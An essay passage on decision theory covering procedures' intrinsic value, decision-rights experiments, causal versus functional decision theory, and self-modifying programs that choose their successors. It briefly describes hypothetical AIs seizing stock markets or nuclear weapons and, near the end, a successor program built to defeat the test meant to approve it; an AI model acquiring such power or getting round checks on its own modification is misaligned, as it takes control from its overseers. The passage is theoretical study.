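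Even if the hypothesis correctly explains why people attribute a separate value to reliable processes, a critic can ask whether they are right to. Misers also begin by wanting money for what it buys and end by wanting it for itself, but most of us would say that they have lost sight of what money is for, not that their unspent coins have become more valuable. Goldman and Olsson answer that philosophers have no evidence about value except their own and other people's intuitions, and that psychology can help to explain those intuitions. This is fair, but an explanation can also undermine an intuition, and this one might. If people prefer knowledge because reliable methods have usually produced good results, their preference is no evidence that such methods have some further value when they don't. The doctor who still gave rule A a bonus because of its old record was in this position.

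Ernest Sosa and other virtue epistemologists explain the extra value differently. They compare an archer who hits the target through skill with one who hits it only because of a gust of wind. Only the skilled archer deserves credit, and Sosa thinks we want to reach the truth through our own performance, not just have it. Riggs compares two owners of identical Olympic gold medals, one who won hers and one who found his on a walk in the woods. Goldman and Olsson doubt that credit can explain everything that separates knowledge from other true beliefs, since a person who reasons perfectly but is right by coincidence has performed as well as one who knows. But they don't deny that people value achievement, and achievement is not obviously a means to anything.

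### Ranking processes along with outcomes

People who want to reach the truth through their own efforts may want the same of their choices. Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that a person's preferences can cover the act of choosing as well as its results. In his example, a guest may be delighted if his host leads him to the most comfortable chair but unwilling to rush over and take it.

Martin Sandbu took up the idea in 2007, in an account of preferences that include how outcomes come about. Suppose a guest takes a slice of cake when there are two left but declines when there is only one. A common condition on rational choice is that if you choose something from a menu, you should still choose it when other options are removed. The guest seems to break this condition, because once the other slice is gone, he declines the one he would have taken.

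He no longer breaks it if we describe each of his options as an outcome paired with a way of getting it. He might value these pairs as follows.

| What he gets | How he gets it | Value to him |
|---|---|---|
| A slice | Taking one and leaving one | 5 |
| No slice | Declining | 3 |
| A slice | Taking the last one | 1 |

In each situation the guest chooses the pair of outcome and process that he values most. If people rank such pairs, we can still require their rankings to be consistent. If the guest prefers the first pair to the second and the second to the third, he must prefer the first to the third. If his host takes away some biscuits he didn't want, he should still choose the same slice of cake, since the way he gets it hasn't changed. And he should treat two situations alike when they offer him the same outcomes by the same processes. We only have to drop the requirement that his choices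 among slices be consistent when we ignore how he gets them.

The same move works for V(D). If utility can depend on the procedure as well as on the outcome, the value of a procedure is

V(D) = Σ P(o | D) × u(o, D), summed over all outcomes o.

The doctor who would give up as many as 8 lives in a hundred to practise by rule A has a utility function of this kind, and the formula sets no limit on the size of the bonus.

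### What people give up to decide for themselves

Economists have measured the extra value people place on making a decision themselves, apart from any effect on what they and others receive. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) devised an experiment to do this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in a paper with the same title, repeated the experiment and explain how it works.

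In the first part, the experimenters pair a principal, who starts with the right to decide, with an agent. Whoever ends up deciding picks one of two projects and chooses, and pays for, an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. In one of the ten games, the principal gets 180 points if her favourite project is chosen and succeeds, 140 if the agent's favourite is chosen and succeeds, and 100 if the chosen project fails. An effort of *e* costs 0.01 × *e*² points.

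The principal states the least effort she would accept from the agent before she learns what effort he has chosen. If he has chosen at least that much, he makes the decision; otherwise, she does. She does best to state the level at which she would be indifferent between deciding and delegating. If she states a higher one, she may keep a decision she would have done better to delegate.

Suppose she cares only about her own expected points. If she decides, her best effort is 40, which gives her 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 − 16 = 116. If the agent decides and chooses effort *e*, she gets 100 + 0.4*e*, because she loses no points for his effort. This equals 116 when *e* is 40, so she should let him decide if his effort is at least 40. If she requires more than 40, we can work out how much she values keeping the decision.

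| Least effort she accepts | Her points if the agent just meets it | Her points if she decides | What she gives up for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 116 | 116 | 0 |
| 60 | 124 | 116 | 8 (7 per cent) |
| 89 | 135.6 | 116 | 19.6 (17 per cent) |

If a principal asks for 89 and the agent has chosen 70, she keeps the decision and gets 116 points, when delegating would have given her 128.

Real participants may dislike risk or care what the agent receives, and either could affect the effort they ask for. To account for this, the experimenters use the second part of the experiment to turn each principal's choices into two lotteries. One has the payoffs and probabilities she would have faced by deciding herself, and the other has those of the worst delegation she was willing to accept. In both, another participant receives what the agent would have received, but nobody decides or delegates anything.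 For each lottery, the principal states the smallest sure payment she would take instead of playing it, under rules that make it best for her to answer truthfully.

If she cares only about who gets what and with what risk, she should price both lotteries the same, because she treated them as equally good in the first part. If she asks more for the delegation lottery, she turned down something better to keep control. The difference between the two prices, as a percentage of the control lottery's price, measures how much she values control.

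Bartling and colleagues found an average value of 16.7 per cent. Buffat and colleagues repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 individual principals and found 17.0 per cent, so the first result is unlikely to have been a fluke. The value was also unrelated to separate measures of how strongly participants disliked losses and how far they overestimated their control over chance events.

Buffat and colleagues also had 30 pairs of people act as principals, and the pairs valued control at 17.6 per cent on average. In 21 pairs, both members were content with how they had reached decisions, and those pairs valued control at only 8.6 per cent. In the other 9, at least one member had felt excluded or had given up at some point, and those pairs valued it at 38.7 per cent. These results don't establish that quarrels make people value control more, because the second group was small and the researchers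 sorted the pairs using a questionnaire they gave out afterwards. People who disagree may also choose less carefully, or those who are keenest on control may be the most likely to fall out.

In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) examined why people want control. They ran versions of the experiment in France and Japan that separated three motives: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control, and only self-reliance had a significant effect. This fits Sosa's archer, who wants to hit the target himself.

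The experiments show that many people will give up some of their own payoff, and some of other people's, to decide for themselves. "Intrinsic" here means only that the value doesn't come from the payoffs in the experiment. By this measure, someone who keeps a decision because it makes her feel competent values control intrinsically, but a philosopher would say she values the feeling for its own sake. Habit could also explain the result. Outside the laboratory, people who give up control often regret it, and they may still want control when they have nothing to fear from giving it up, as Goldman and Olsson's hypothesis would lead us to expect.

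Even if participants value control for its own sake, it doesn't follow that they should. Buffat and colleagues treat the 17 per cent as a possible source of waste, because a firm's shareholders want good results and don't care which manager produces them. A manager who keeps decisions that a subordinate would make better is spending the shareholders' money on something only she enjoys. But many people think a patient who insists on choosing between two treatments herself is entitled to do so, and may be right to want to, even if her doctor would choose slightly better. The manager and the patient could value control by the same percentage, so we can't distinguish their cases by measuring how much they want it. We need a view about when it is good for people to run their own affairs.

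### Alice's machine and Carol's

Decision theorists have mostly been reluctant to say what people ought to want. Benja Fallenstein, writing in 2012 about the standard axioms of expected utility, thought it would be a mistake to rule out caring about procedures. A sensible person might care which planning algorithm her AI used, even if it worked. For example, she might not want the AI to have planned her whole life in advance, or she might object if its planning involved simulating conscious people. Fallenstein therefore defines an outcome as a record of everything about the world that matters to a person for its own sake, including which algorithm runs if she cares about that.

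Fallenstein's one restriction is that a person must state her wish as a property of the world, which doesn't change with whoever is deciding. Suppose Alice and Carol each have an AI, with identical programs and beliefs. Alice's has taken over the stock markets, and Carol's has seized the world's nuclear weapons and guards them well. Neither wants to blow up the Earth, but only Carol's could. Each is programmed to make as many paperclips as possible if it can blow up the Earth, and as many staples as possible otherwise.

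If an accident destroys Carol's AI, Alice's will fill the world with staples, and if it destroys Alice's, Carol's will fill it with paperclips. So each has a reason to get in the other's way, although one program is a copy of the other. Fallenstein concludes that the instruction describes a way of picking a direction in which to steer the world, rather than a direction itself, and that the result depends on who follows it. A reader objected that preferences containing the word "I" were never the same preferences. Fallenstein agreed that what to call "the same direction" is partly a matter of definition, but thought the definition useful.

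The restriction still allows selfishness, because "Alice survives" is as much a property of the world as "everyone survives". But it does require people to work out what they want. If our doctor says she wants to treat patients by rule A, she might want every patient to have a doctor who uses A, or she might want to use A herself, whatever her colleagues do. If she must either treat a patient by rule B or hand him over to a colleague who will use A, the first wish favours handing him over. The second might favour keeping him, but only if she could use A herself. The participants in the decision-rights experiment seem to have had wishes of the second kind, since each wanted a particular person to decide.

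Some wishes may not be translatable. A patient who wakes from an operation with no memory of her name can want her own pain to stop without knowing whether she wants this for Alice or for Carol. We could say she wants it for the person in that bed, but only after she has worked out which bed she is in. This is a minor difficulty for someone writing instructions for a machine, who has to decide what counts as success, but it matters more if the restriction is supposed to apply to everyone's desires.

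### Redescribing a choice

If anything about a decision can be part of its outcome, it may be impossible for anyone's choices to be inconsistent. Fallenstein raises this worry with the example of a manager, Alice, who has decided to give Bob the same bonus as last year. She then hears of a project in another division that he would love, but she can't spare him and decides not to recommend him. She feels bad about this and gives him a larger bonus. An option she didn't take has changed her choice between two bonuses that were available all along. She can defend herself by saying that "a larger bonus for a man I have held back" is a different outcome from "a larger bonus", but anyone could defend any pair of choices in a similar way.

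Suppose someone with an orange pays $1 to exchange it for a pear, another $1 to exchange the pear for a peach, and a third to get the orange back. Economists use such cases to argue that circular preferences are irrational, since she has spent $3 and has the same fruit as before. She might answer that an orange she has exchanged and recovered is better than one she has had all along. If it is worth over $3 more to her, she has gained from the trades.

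We can't refute her from those three trades alone, but her answer has consequences for other choices. If she means it, she should gladly pay a friend $3 to take her orange and return it through the same trades, and she should be disappointed if he returns it for free without them. If his offer doesn't interest her, she doesn't care about the difference she described. Fallenstein uses this point to answer the worry. Alice may care about anything, but she doesn't in fact care about most things, and she must be indifferent between acts that give her the same chances of the same outcomes.

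Suppose a parent has one old car to give to one of her two children. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. If either child's getting the car is worth 10 to her, the toss is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as giving it to the elder, so expected utility theory seems unable to account for her preference. She could reply that she values each child's having a 50 per cent chance. Fallenstein thinks this can't be right, and imagines her instead asking the children's eccentric old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better. If she thinks either answer equally likely, each child again has a 50 per cent chance, but she probably wouldn't want to decide that way.

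If she valued equal chances, she would want to toss again after the coin favoured the younger child, because the elder would then have no chance of getting the car. She would keep tossing and never hand over the keys. More plausibly, she values settling the matter by a fair toss, so that "the younger child got the car by a toss" is worth 11 and "the younger child got the car because I said so" is worth 10. She then prefers tossing to choosing or asking the teacher, and has no reason to toss twice.

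So redescription lets a person's preferences include procedures, but it commits her to other choices, some of which she may not want to make. An observer who sees only one choice can't show that she violated the axioms, because some description always makes that choice the best available. The axioms become a constraint only when we know what she cares about, or have seen her choose often enough to guess well. They are more useful to the parent herself, who can ask whether she would give something up for the difference she has just described.

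### Wanting not to maximise

The wish not to maximise expected utility, which Schwarz discusses in *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, causes trouble even for someone who states it sincerely and keeps to it. Decision theorists usually let people value whatever they like. Someone could value being practically rational, or value not being so, perhaps because he finds calculating people tiresome.

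Suppose this man is choosing between an apple, which is worth 1 to him, and a banana, which is worth 0. Choosing an option that maximises expected utility is worth −2 to him. He is certain what each choice will bring, so the expected utility of a choice is the sum of these values. There are three possibilities.

1. Only the apple maximises expected utility. Then the apple is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the banana is worth 0. The banana is better, so the apple doesn't maximise expected utility after all.
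2. Only the banana maximises expected utility. Then the apple is worth 1 and the banana is worth 0 − 2 = −2. The apple is better, so the banana doesn't maximise expected utility after all.
3. Both maximise expected utility, which means they are equally good. Then the apple is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and the banana is worth 0 − 2 = −2. The apple is better, so they aren't equally good.

If both options had an expected utility, one of these would have to be true. Schwarz concludes that at least one option has no well-defined expected utility.

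Whether a contradiction arises depends on the size of the penalty. If maximising were worth only −0.5, the apple would be worth 0.5 and the banana 0 on the first supposition, so the apple could be the best option without contradiction. Schwarz thinks the problem can arise even if the wish is no stronger than the man's other desires, and a weak wish does cause it when little else is at stake. If he had to choose between two apples worth 1 and 0.8, a penalty of 0.5 would again make all three cases contradictory. If his options are otherwise equally good, there is no contradiction, but his wish is still frustrated, because both options maximise expected utility and he incurs the penalty whichever he takes. Schwarz suggests that someone who wanted only not to maximise would always be in that position.

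Wanting to maximise also has an odd result. If maximising has a value of 2 instead of −2, two cases are consistent. Either only the apple maximises, so it is worth 3 and the banana 0, or only the banana maximises, so it is worth 2 and the apple 1. The man's values no longer determine which fruit he should take, because a large enough bonus for choosing the best option can make either fruit the best.

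Fallenstein's agents can avoid this problem because a wish about which algorithm runs concerns something that happens. Suppose the man assigns −2 to doing sums before he eats. Taking the apple is worth −1 after a calculation and 1 without one, so he should take it without calculating. This maximises expected utility, but he doesn't mind, because he objects to a method of deciding that he hasn't used. Schwarz's man objects to a choice's being best by all his values, including this objection, so the value of his options depends on which is best, which in turn depends on their value.

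He could keep something close to his wish by not counting the wish itself when he works out which option is best. For example, he might want to avoid whichever option is best by his taste in fruit alone. The apple is best by that standard, so it carries the penalty and is worth −1, while the banana is worth 0. He should therefore take the banana. This satisfies his wish, although he has still maximised according to all his values together.

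## Procedures that choose their successors, from 2010

Schwarz's man wants to stop maximising expected utility, and he could. But he would have to choose another procedure to replace it, and he could only make that choice by maximising expected utility.

V_T(D) is the value that a follower of theory T would assign to using procedure D from now on. A procedure is self-endorsing if it selects itself when an agent uses it to choose among procedures. For T, this means that no available D has a higher V_T(D) than V_T(T). The value depends on T because followers of different theories calculate P(o | D) differently, so they can disagree about a procedure's value even when they want the same outcomes. Whether a theory endorses itself also depends on the situations the agent expects to face. A follower of causal decision theory who expects to choose only between apples and bananas has no reason to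 replace it, but one who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor tomorrow does.

### A program about to meet its copy

Soares and Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), they ask whether programmers need to settle any of this, since an agent that followed causal decision theory and could rewrite its own code might correct the theory's faults by itself.

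Their test case is a deterministic program whose only goal is its own payoff and which will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The program's payoffs are as follows.

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The program defects | 3 | 1 |

Events happen in this order:

1. The program has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Somebody copies it.
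3. Each of the two programs has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. They play, without communicating.

At step 1, the program can foresee that if it keeps reasoning causally, so will its copy, and both will defect and get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, both will cooperate and get 2. Its code at step 1 is a cause of what both players do at step 4, so causal decision theory recommends the rewrite.

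Suppose the program misses that chance and reconsiders at step 3. Let p be the probability that the other program will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Rewriting itself to cooperate would now lower the program's expected payoff by 1 whatever p is, because it can no longer affect the other program's code. Both programs leave their code unchanged, defect and get 1.

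The program has the same preferences at both steps. How it will decide matters to it only while its procedure can cause something it prefers, and the copying prevents most of those effects. A causal decision theorist will say this is correct. A programmer who could alter only one of the two programs at step 3, and wanted that one to do well, should certainly make it defect.

Soares and Fallenstein also work out that if the program could choose any successor at step 1, it would choose one that always does what would have been best by the causal reasoning available then. If one of Newcomb's predictors examined the program the day before the rewriting and another examined it the day after, the successor would take both boxes from the first predictor and one box from the second. On average it would get far less from the first, although the two problems differ only in when the predictor examined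 the program.

This could be a serious weakness, because anyone who had kept the original code could exploit it. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy program's original code and can release a virus that will cost them $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay. The program could commit now to refusing, but it reasons that his prediction depends on the old code, which it can no longer change. If he is going to attack anyway, the commitment would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. A program certain that he would attack would pay $49 million to stop somebody from making it refuse.

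Evidential decision theory doesn't always endorse itself either. Suppose there is a 0.4 per cent chance that a scandal has cost an investor who follows the theory $150 million. An honest researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict perfectly what she will do, asks her for $100 million. He sends the request only if there is no scandal and she will pay, or there is a scandal and she won't. Once she has the request, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so she pays, because she would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. Before any request arrives, she can see that being disposed to pay doesn't change the chance of a scandal and loses her an average of 0.996 × 100 = $99.6 million more than being disposed to refuse. If she could change her decision procedure at that point, she would therefore make herself refuse.

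### Choosing for every copy at once

In 2010 Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation she carries out, wherever it runs. Yudkowsky and Soares developed the idea further in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), presenting their theory as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. They compare an agent and her copy to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. But if both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green wouldn't change the other's color.

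Suppose the agent has observed x. Causal decision theory recommends the act *a* with the highest value of

E(U | do(act = *a*), x),

where "do" means that we set the act to *a* and change only what the act causes. Functional decision theory recommends the *a* with the highest value of

E(U | do(output of this procedure on x = *a*)),

where we also change whatever else depends on that output, including the behaviour of copies and the guesses of good predictors. A program that follows this rule compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, both before and after the copying. It cooperates without rewriting itself, and rewriting itself to defect at step 3 would gain nothing, because the copy would do the same. In this game, therefore, the theory endorses itself. It also recommends chewing gum in the case of the throat abscesses, since a gene doesn't predict or copy anyone's reasoning.

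Yudkowsky and Soares reject one way for such an agent to choose a procedure, in which she goes through a list of procedures, works out how well she would do with each, and imitates the best one. The problem is that Newcomb's predictor examines the agent as she really is, including her use of the list. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor responding as if her actual procedure behaved like the one she was considering. She would then be asking what would happen if her own procedure had a different output, which was the original question.

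If a deterministic procedure outputs "cooperate" in some situation, it is as impossible for it to output "defect" there as for 6288 + 1048 to be 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general account of how to reason from impossible suppositions like this. They think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians already discuss what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. The comparison is a good one while the agent is still working out what to do, but it is less helpful to an observer who already knows the output and wants to say what would have happened otherwise.

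Soares and Fallenstein show how this can fail badly in an earlier, proof-based version of the theory. That version searches for a proof that some output would lead to the best outcome, then the second best, and so on, and recommends the output in the first proof it finds. Suppose High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1, and we ask what would be best for a program that always outputs Low. We can prove that the program doesn't output Medium. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so we can also prove that if it outputs Medium it gets 3, and the search may recommend Medium. This mistake can't occur when the program is the search itself, because the search would then output what it had proved it wouldn't.

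Even then, the search can recommend a bad policy. In a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev, a person and a program each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person has heard that the program is very good at predicting people, so he writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, since anything higher would get it nothing. If the person had known that the program always wrote 5, his best choice would have been 5, and the program would have made $5. So before the game, the program might have had a good reason to replace itself with a much simpler one.

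### What Schwarz objects to

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) describes someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because the blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people and seldom threatens anyone who would refuse. Schwarz replies that this person has already been threatened, so not being blackmailed isn't one of his options.

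The theory recommends refusing only if the blackmailer hardly ever makes a mistake. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and a proportion r of those who wouldn't. People who would pay lose $1, and the others lose $1,000,000r on average, so refusing is the better policy only if r is less than one in a million. If r is larger, the theory recommends paying, as Schwarz does. If r is that small, the theory's defenders can say that almost nobody who would refuse is ever threatened, but Schwarz is asking what the few who are threatened should do.

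A reader strengthened this reply by arguing that if the blackmailer is infallible, a functional decision theorist can't be in this position at all. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer, and that he doubted whether average success across a population was the right test. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, regardless of how the problems came about. By that test, selfish causal reasoners usually do better, since they pay the dollar and take the extra $1,000. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

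He grants that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole life would consider which problems its decision procedure was likely to lead it into. But he argues that such an engineer wouldn't always build an agent that follows functional decision theory. Suppose a man would be miserable if he had children, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So the theory recommends that he have children. A man who reasons causally will see that he already exists, remain childless and have a better life. Nothing in the man's character affected his father's choice, so an engineer who cared about the man's welfare would make him a causal reasoner.

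Defenders could answer that if the father had also reasoned causally, the son would not exist. The son does well only because his father decided differently. This is a fair point about how families of causal reasoners would do, but the engineer was designing one person.

Schwarz also thinks a simpler way to build agents that resist blackmail and cooperate with their copies is to change what they care about. Suppose two identical prisoners each get 1 year if both stay silent and 5 years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. A prisoner who cares as much about the other's sentence as her own will add the two together.

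| | The other stays silent | The other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| She stays silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| She confesses | 10 years | 10 years |

Silence is now never worse and sometimes better, so causal decision theory can recommend it. Similarly, someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse to pay a blackmailer. These agents still take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor, but Schwarz thinks such predictors are too rare to matter. His proposal helps explain why ordinary people pay the driver who rescues them from the desert. It doesn't help a programmer who has to build a purely selfish agent. Schwarz allows that such an agent might do better over its life with functional decision theory in a world like ours, but he denies that this makes its choices rational.

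### Carlsmith and Soares on what "you" control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds a case involving a perfect copy more convincing than Newcomb's problem. He imagines that he is a deterministic program and that he and his copy are in identical rooms, each with a whiteboard. Whatever he writes on his whiteboard will also appear on the other, even if the rooms are light years apart. Carlsmith concludes that in some sense he controls what happens in the other room without causing it, though he finds this extremely strange.

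In notes on Carlsmith's essay, Soares replied that the case seems strange only if "you" refers to one of the two bodies. He thinks that if the same mind is running in both rooms, no further fact determines which of them is you. On his view, when you write on the whiteboard, you write in both rooms, and you don't control one body through the other any more than a person raising both hands controls one hand through the other.

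Most real cases are less extreme, because two people may share a way of reasoning about some simple problem and little else. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, and either could catch a hare alone. They might both do the same calculation and go after the stag. Now suppose each has to draw a picture to make a child laugh, and they get a bonus if the pictures are identical. The pictures will almost certainly differ, because each depends on the hunter's own memories and sense of humour. Soares concludes that the shared calculation determined what both hunters did in the stag hunt, and that neither controlled the other even there.

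Carlsmith answered that he identifies with his whole self, so if a very different creature far away shared his decision algorithm, he would still feel that he was controlling something else. He asked whether he controlled the algorithm's output. Soares said that, for him, the algorithm controlled what he did. He admitted that this is less true of people who are still torn between theories of rational choice, since their personalities and the arguments they have just heard also affect their decisions. Carlsmith thought the disagreement might soon become one about the best way to talk.

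The question seems partly verbal, but the more a decision depends on the particulars of a person's life and state of mind, the less likely it is to match anyone else's. Someone who follows a simple rule in the prisoner's dilemma can expect anyone who follows the same rule to choose as she does. If a sleepless night and a quarrel with her brother affect her choice, only a very detailed copy of her would be sure to choose the same way.

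Soares and Carlsmith also discussed the traveller whose driver rescued him from the desert because the driver predicted that the traveller would pay him. Now that the traveller is safely in the city, he seems able to keep the money. Soares thinks this is not a real possibility if the driver predicts accurately, since someone who wouldn't pay would still be in the desert. Carlsmith asked whether the traveller could keep the money and thereby make the driver wrong. Soares replied that this treats the driver's accuracy as something the traveller controls. He would instead separate two cases, and say that the traveller should keep the money if the driver merely guessed, but pay if the driver reasoned correctly about him. A causal decision theorist will accept the first verdict and reject the second, because the traveller is already safe whether or not he pays.

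### Where each theory intervenes

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli use diagrams to represent these disagreements. In an ordinary causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a node for whatever determines how each variable behaves. For a decision, this node is the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she will do given each possible observation.

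In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's rule to her act. Another path runs from her rule to the prediction, because the predictor bases the prediction on the rule. The act and the prediction together determine what she gets. The theories use this graph in different ways:

- Evidential decision theory treats the act as news. Learning that she takes one box tells us about her rule, which tells us about the prediction.
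- Causal decision theory sets the act from outside. This cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act no longer tells us anything about the prediction.
- Functional decision theory sets the rule, and the change spreads to both the act and the prediction.

The theories can also differ about whether the agent should use what she has seen. Under an "updateful" theory, she chooses an act based on her observations. Under an "updateless" one, she follows the rule that would have been best before she observed anything. MacDermott and colleagues combine these two distinctions into six theories and compare them in three problems. In the second problem, the agent can see that the million is in the box.

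| | Newcomb's problem | The same with both boxes transparent | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, updateful | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateful | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Functional, updateful | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Evidential, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Causal, updateless | One box | One box | Defect |
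| Functional, updateless | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The usual versions of evidential and causal decision theory are updateful, while functional decision theory is updateless. The table separates two features of functional decision theory that are easy to confuse. The theory leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version because it is updateless, and an updateless causal theory does the same. But it cooperates with a copy because of how it treats a change to the rule.

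We can imagine changing the program's rule after the copying in two ways. We could alter the code in one machine, which would leave the other as it was, or we could suppose that this code produces a different decision wherever it runs, which would change both. MacDermott and colleagues call the first notion of causation physical and the second logical. Before the copying, the two notions give the same result, since altering the only machine will also alter the copy made from it. This is why the causal reasoner and the functional one agree at step 1 and disagree at step 3.

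Under the physical notion, researchers can in principle find out what an act causes by assigning acts at random to similar agents and recording what happens. But nobody can yet say what experiment would show the effects of changing an abstract computation everywhere at once. MacDermott and colleagues therefore suggest using the updateless evidential theory instead. It gives the same answers in all three problems and needs only observed correlations. They think it differs from functional decision theory only in cases, such as the one about gum, that some philosophers consider badly defined.

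The graphs also deal with a puzzle about predictions that the agent can see. Suppose the predictor fills the transparent box if and only if he expects her to take one box, and her rule is to take one box only if it is empty. Whatever he predicts will be false. In a graph, her act and the prediction would determine each other, forming a circle. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having the predictor respond to her rule rather than to her act. He fills the box if she would take one box on seeing it full. She would take both, so he leaves it empty. She then takes only one box, but his prediction is still correct because it was about what she would do if the box were full.

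### Whether self-endorsement is a good sign

Yudkowsky and Soares write that they expect the correct decision theory to "endorse its own use". They criticize causal decision theory because, by its own standard, people should give it up before they meet a predictor. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this implication and think it rational for the theory's recommendation to change over time.

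Passing the test of choosing itself can't be enough to justify a procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention a silly one, alphabetical decision theory, which selects whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A follower choosing among the alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional theories will choose the alphabetical one, and will keep choosing it however badly her life goes. The successor that the causal program designs for itself is more sensible, but it too will keep itself forever, since it judges every later change by the reasoning available on one particular day. It will go on treating Newcomb's two predictors differently, because by its own standard this is not a mistake.

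A good procedure can also fail the test of endorsing itself. If a billionaire offered $10 million to anyone who permanently gave up functional decision theory, the theory would usually recommend taking the money. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this offer unfair, and they could require a theory to endorse itself only in fair problems. Causal decision theory still fails when the program is about to meet its copy, since nobody there rewards or penalises the program for how it reasons. But Schwarz doubts that anyone has defined fairness in a way that doesn't already favour functional decision theory. Kagan's objection to Gauthier applies here too, so causal decision theory's advice to abandon itself is no evidence that a rival theory is true.

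The test does show that if a theory tells people to maximise their own payoff but recommends a different procedure whenever they can still change, its followers will want to bind themselves and will give up some payoff to do so. This is a loss by their own standards, and someone designing an agent should take it into account. But it belongs in V(D) with the agent's other losses, and a procedure deserves no extra credit for endorsing itself.

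*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) helps clarify the limits of the test by distinguishing changes that a system judges by a fixed criterion from changes to the criterion itself. The causal program's rewriting is the first kind, because the program uses causal reasoning to approve its new procedure. Suppose it tried to replace causal reasoning as its standard. If it used causal reasoning to approve the replacement, causal reasoning would still be its final standard. If it let the new standard approve itself, alphabetical decision theory could pass too.

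Trusting one's own approval can also be dangerous. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) draws on a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, who showed that if a formal theory of arithmetic can prove "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true", it can already prove φ. The paper applies the same pattern to a policy of endorsing a claim once one has verified that the endorsement would make it true. Under this policy, a trusted financial regulator would be justified in announcing that a certain bank will fail, because the announcement would start a run on the bank and so make itself true. Real institutions don't reason like formal theories, so the theorem doesn't show that they must behave in this way. But "everyone should use this procedure" could easily be self-fulfilling in the same way, if the procedure works well only because everyone uses it.

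*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers an independent test that compares a program with a proposed successor and either approves or rejects the change. The test is sound if it approves only real improvements and complete if it approves all of them. The paper proves that for sufficiently expressive programs, no test that a computer can always finish is both sound and complete. For example, a successor could contain the test, run it on itself, and perform well only if the test rejects it. The test must then either approve a bad program or reject a good one. A test that rejects everything is sound, but an agent that relied on it would never change its first procedure.

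An agent that accepts changes too readily has a different problem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a conflict, which Wang and colleagues identified in 2025, between modifying oneself to gain utility and remaining able to learn. If an agent keeps enlarging the range of hypotheses it can represent, it may no longer learn anything general from a limited amount of correction. Our doctor would run into this if she added an exception to rule A for every patient it had failed. By her records, the revised rule would save 100 patients in 100, so keeping it would seem right to her. But she would learn almost nothing about the next patient from exceptions that each describe one past patient.

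An agent can't get around these limits by revising how it revises itself. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that a single program can simulate an agent that rewrites itself any number of times, including the part that does the rewriting. Such an agent therefore can't settle any question that no fixed program with the same resources can settle. The theorem concerns what programs can compute at all, so rewriting may still make an agent faster or more accurate. The theorem also lets us treat a program and all the successors it would choose as one procedure, and ask how well that procedure does. In the game against the copy, a causal program gets 2 if it starts before the copying and 1 if it starts afterwards. A functional program gets 2 either way.

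## Doubt about which rule is right, from 2014

A program that designs its own successor evaluates it by a theory its programmers supplied, but people often can't decide which theory to use. Suppose our doctor, whose rule A reliably saves 90 patients in every hundred, hears of a new rule C. It saves either 100 or 84, with equal probability, depending on which strain of a disease is going round. C saves 92 on average, but it might lose six patients whom A would have saved. If she should go by the average, she should adopt C. If the worst case deserves extra weight, perhaps she should keep A. Even with all the medical facts she could want, she doesn't know which of these standards is right.

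She could look for a rule for people who are unsure how to weigh risks, such as "act on the view you think most likely to be correct". But she may doubt that rule too, and then need another rule for that doubt, and so on. Unlike the regress about the time and effort of thinking, this one would remain even if thinking were instant and effortless.

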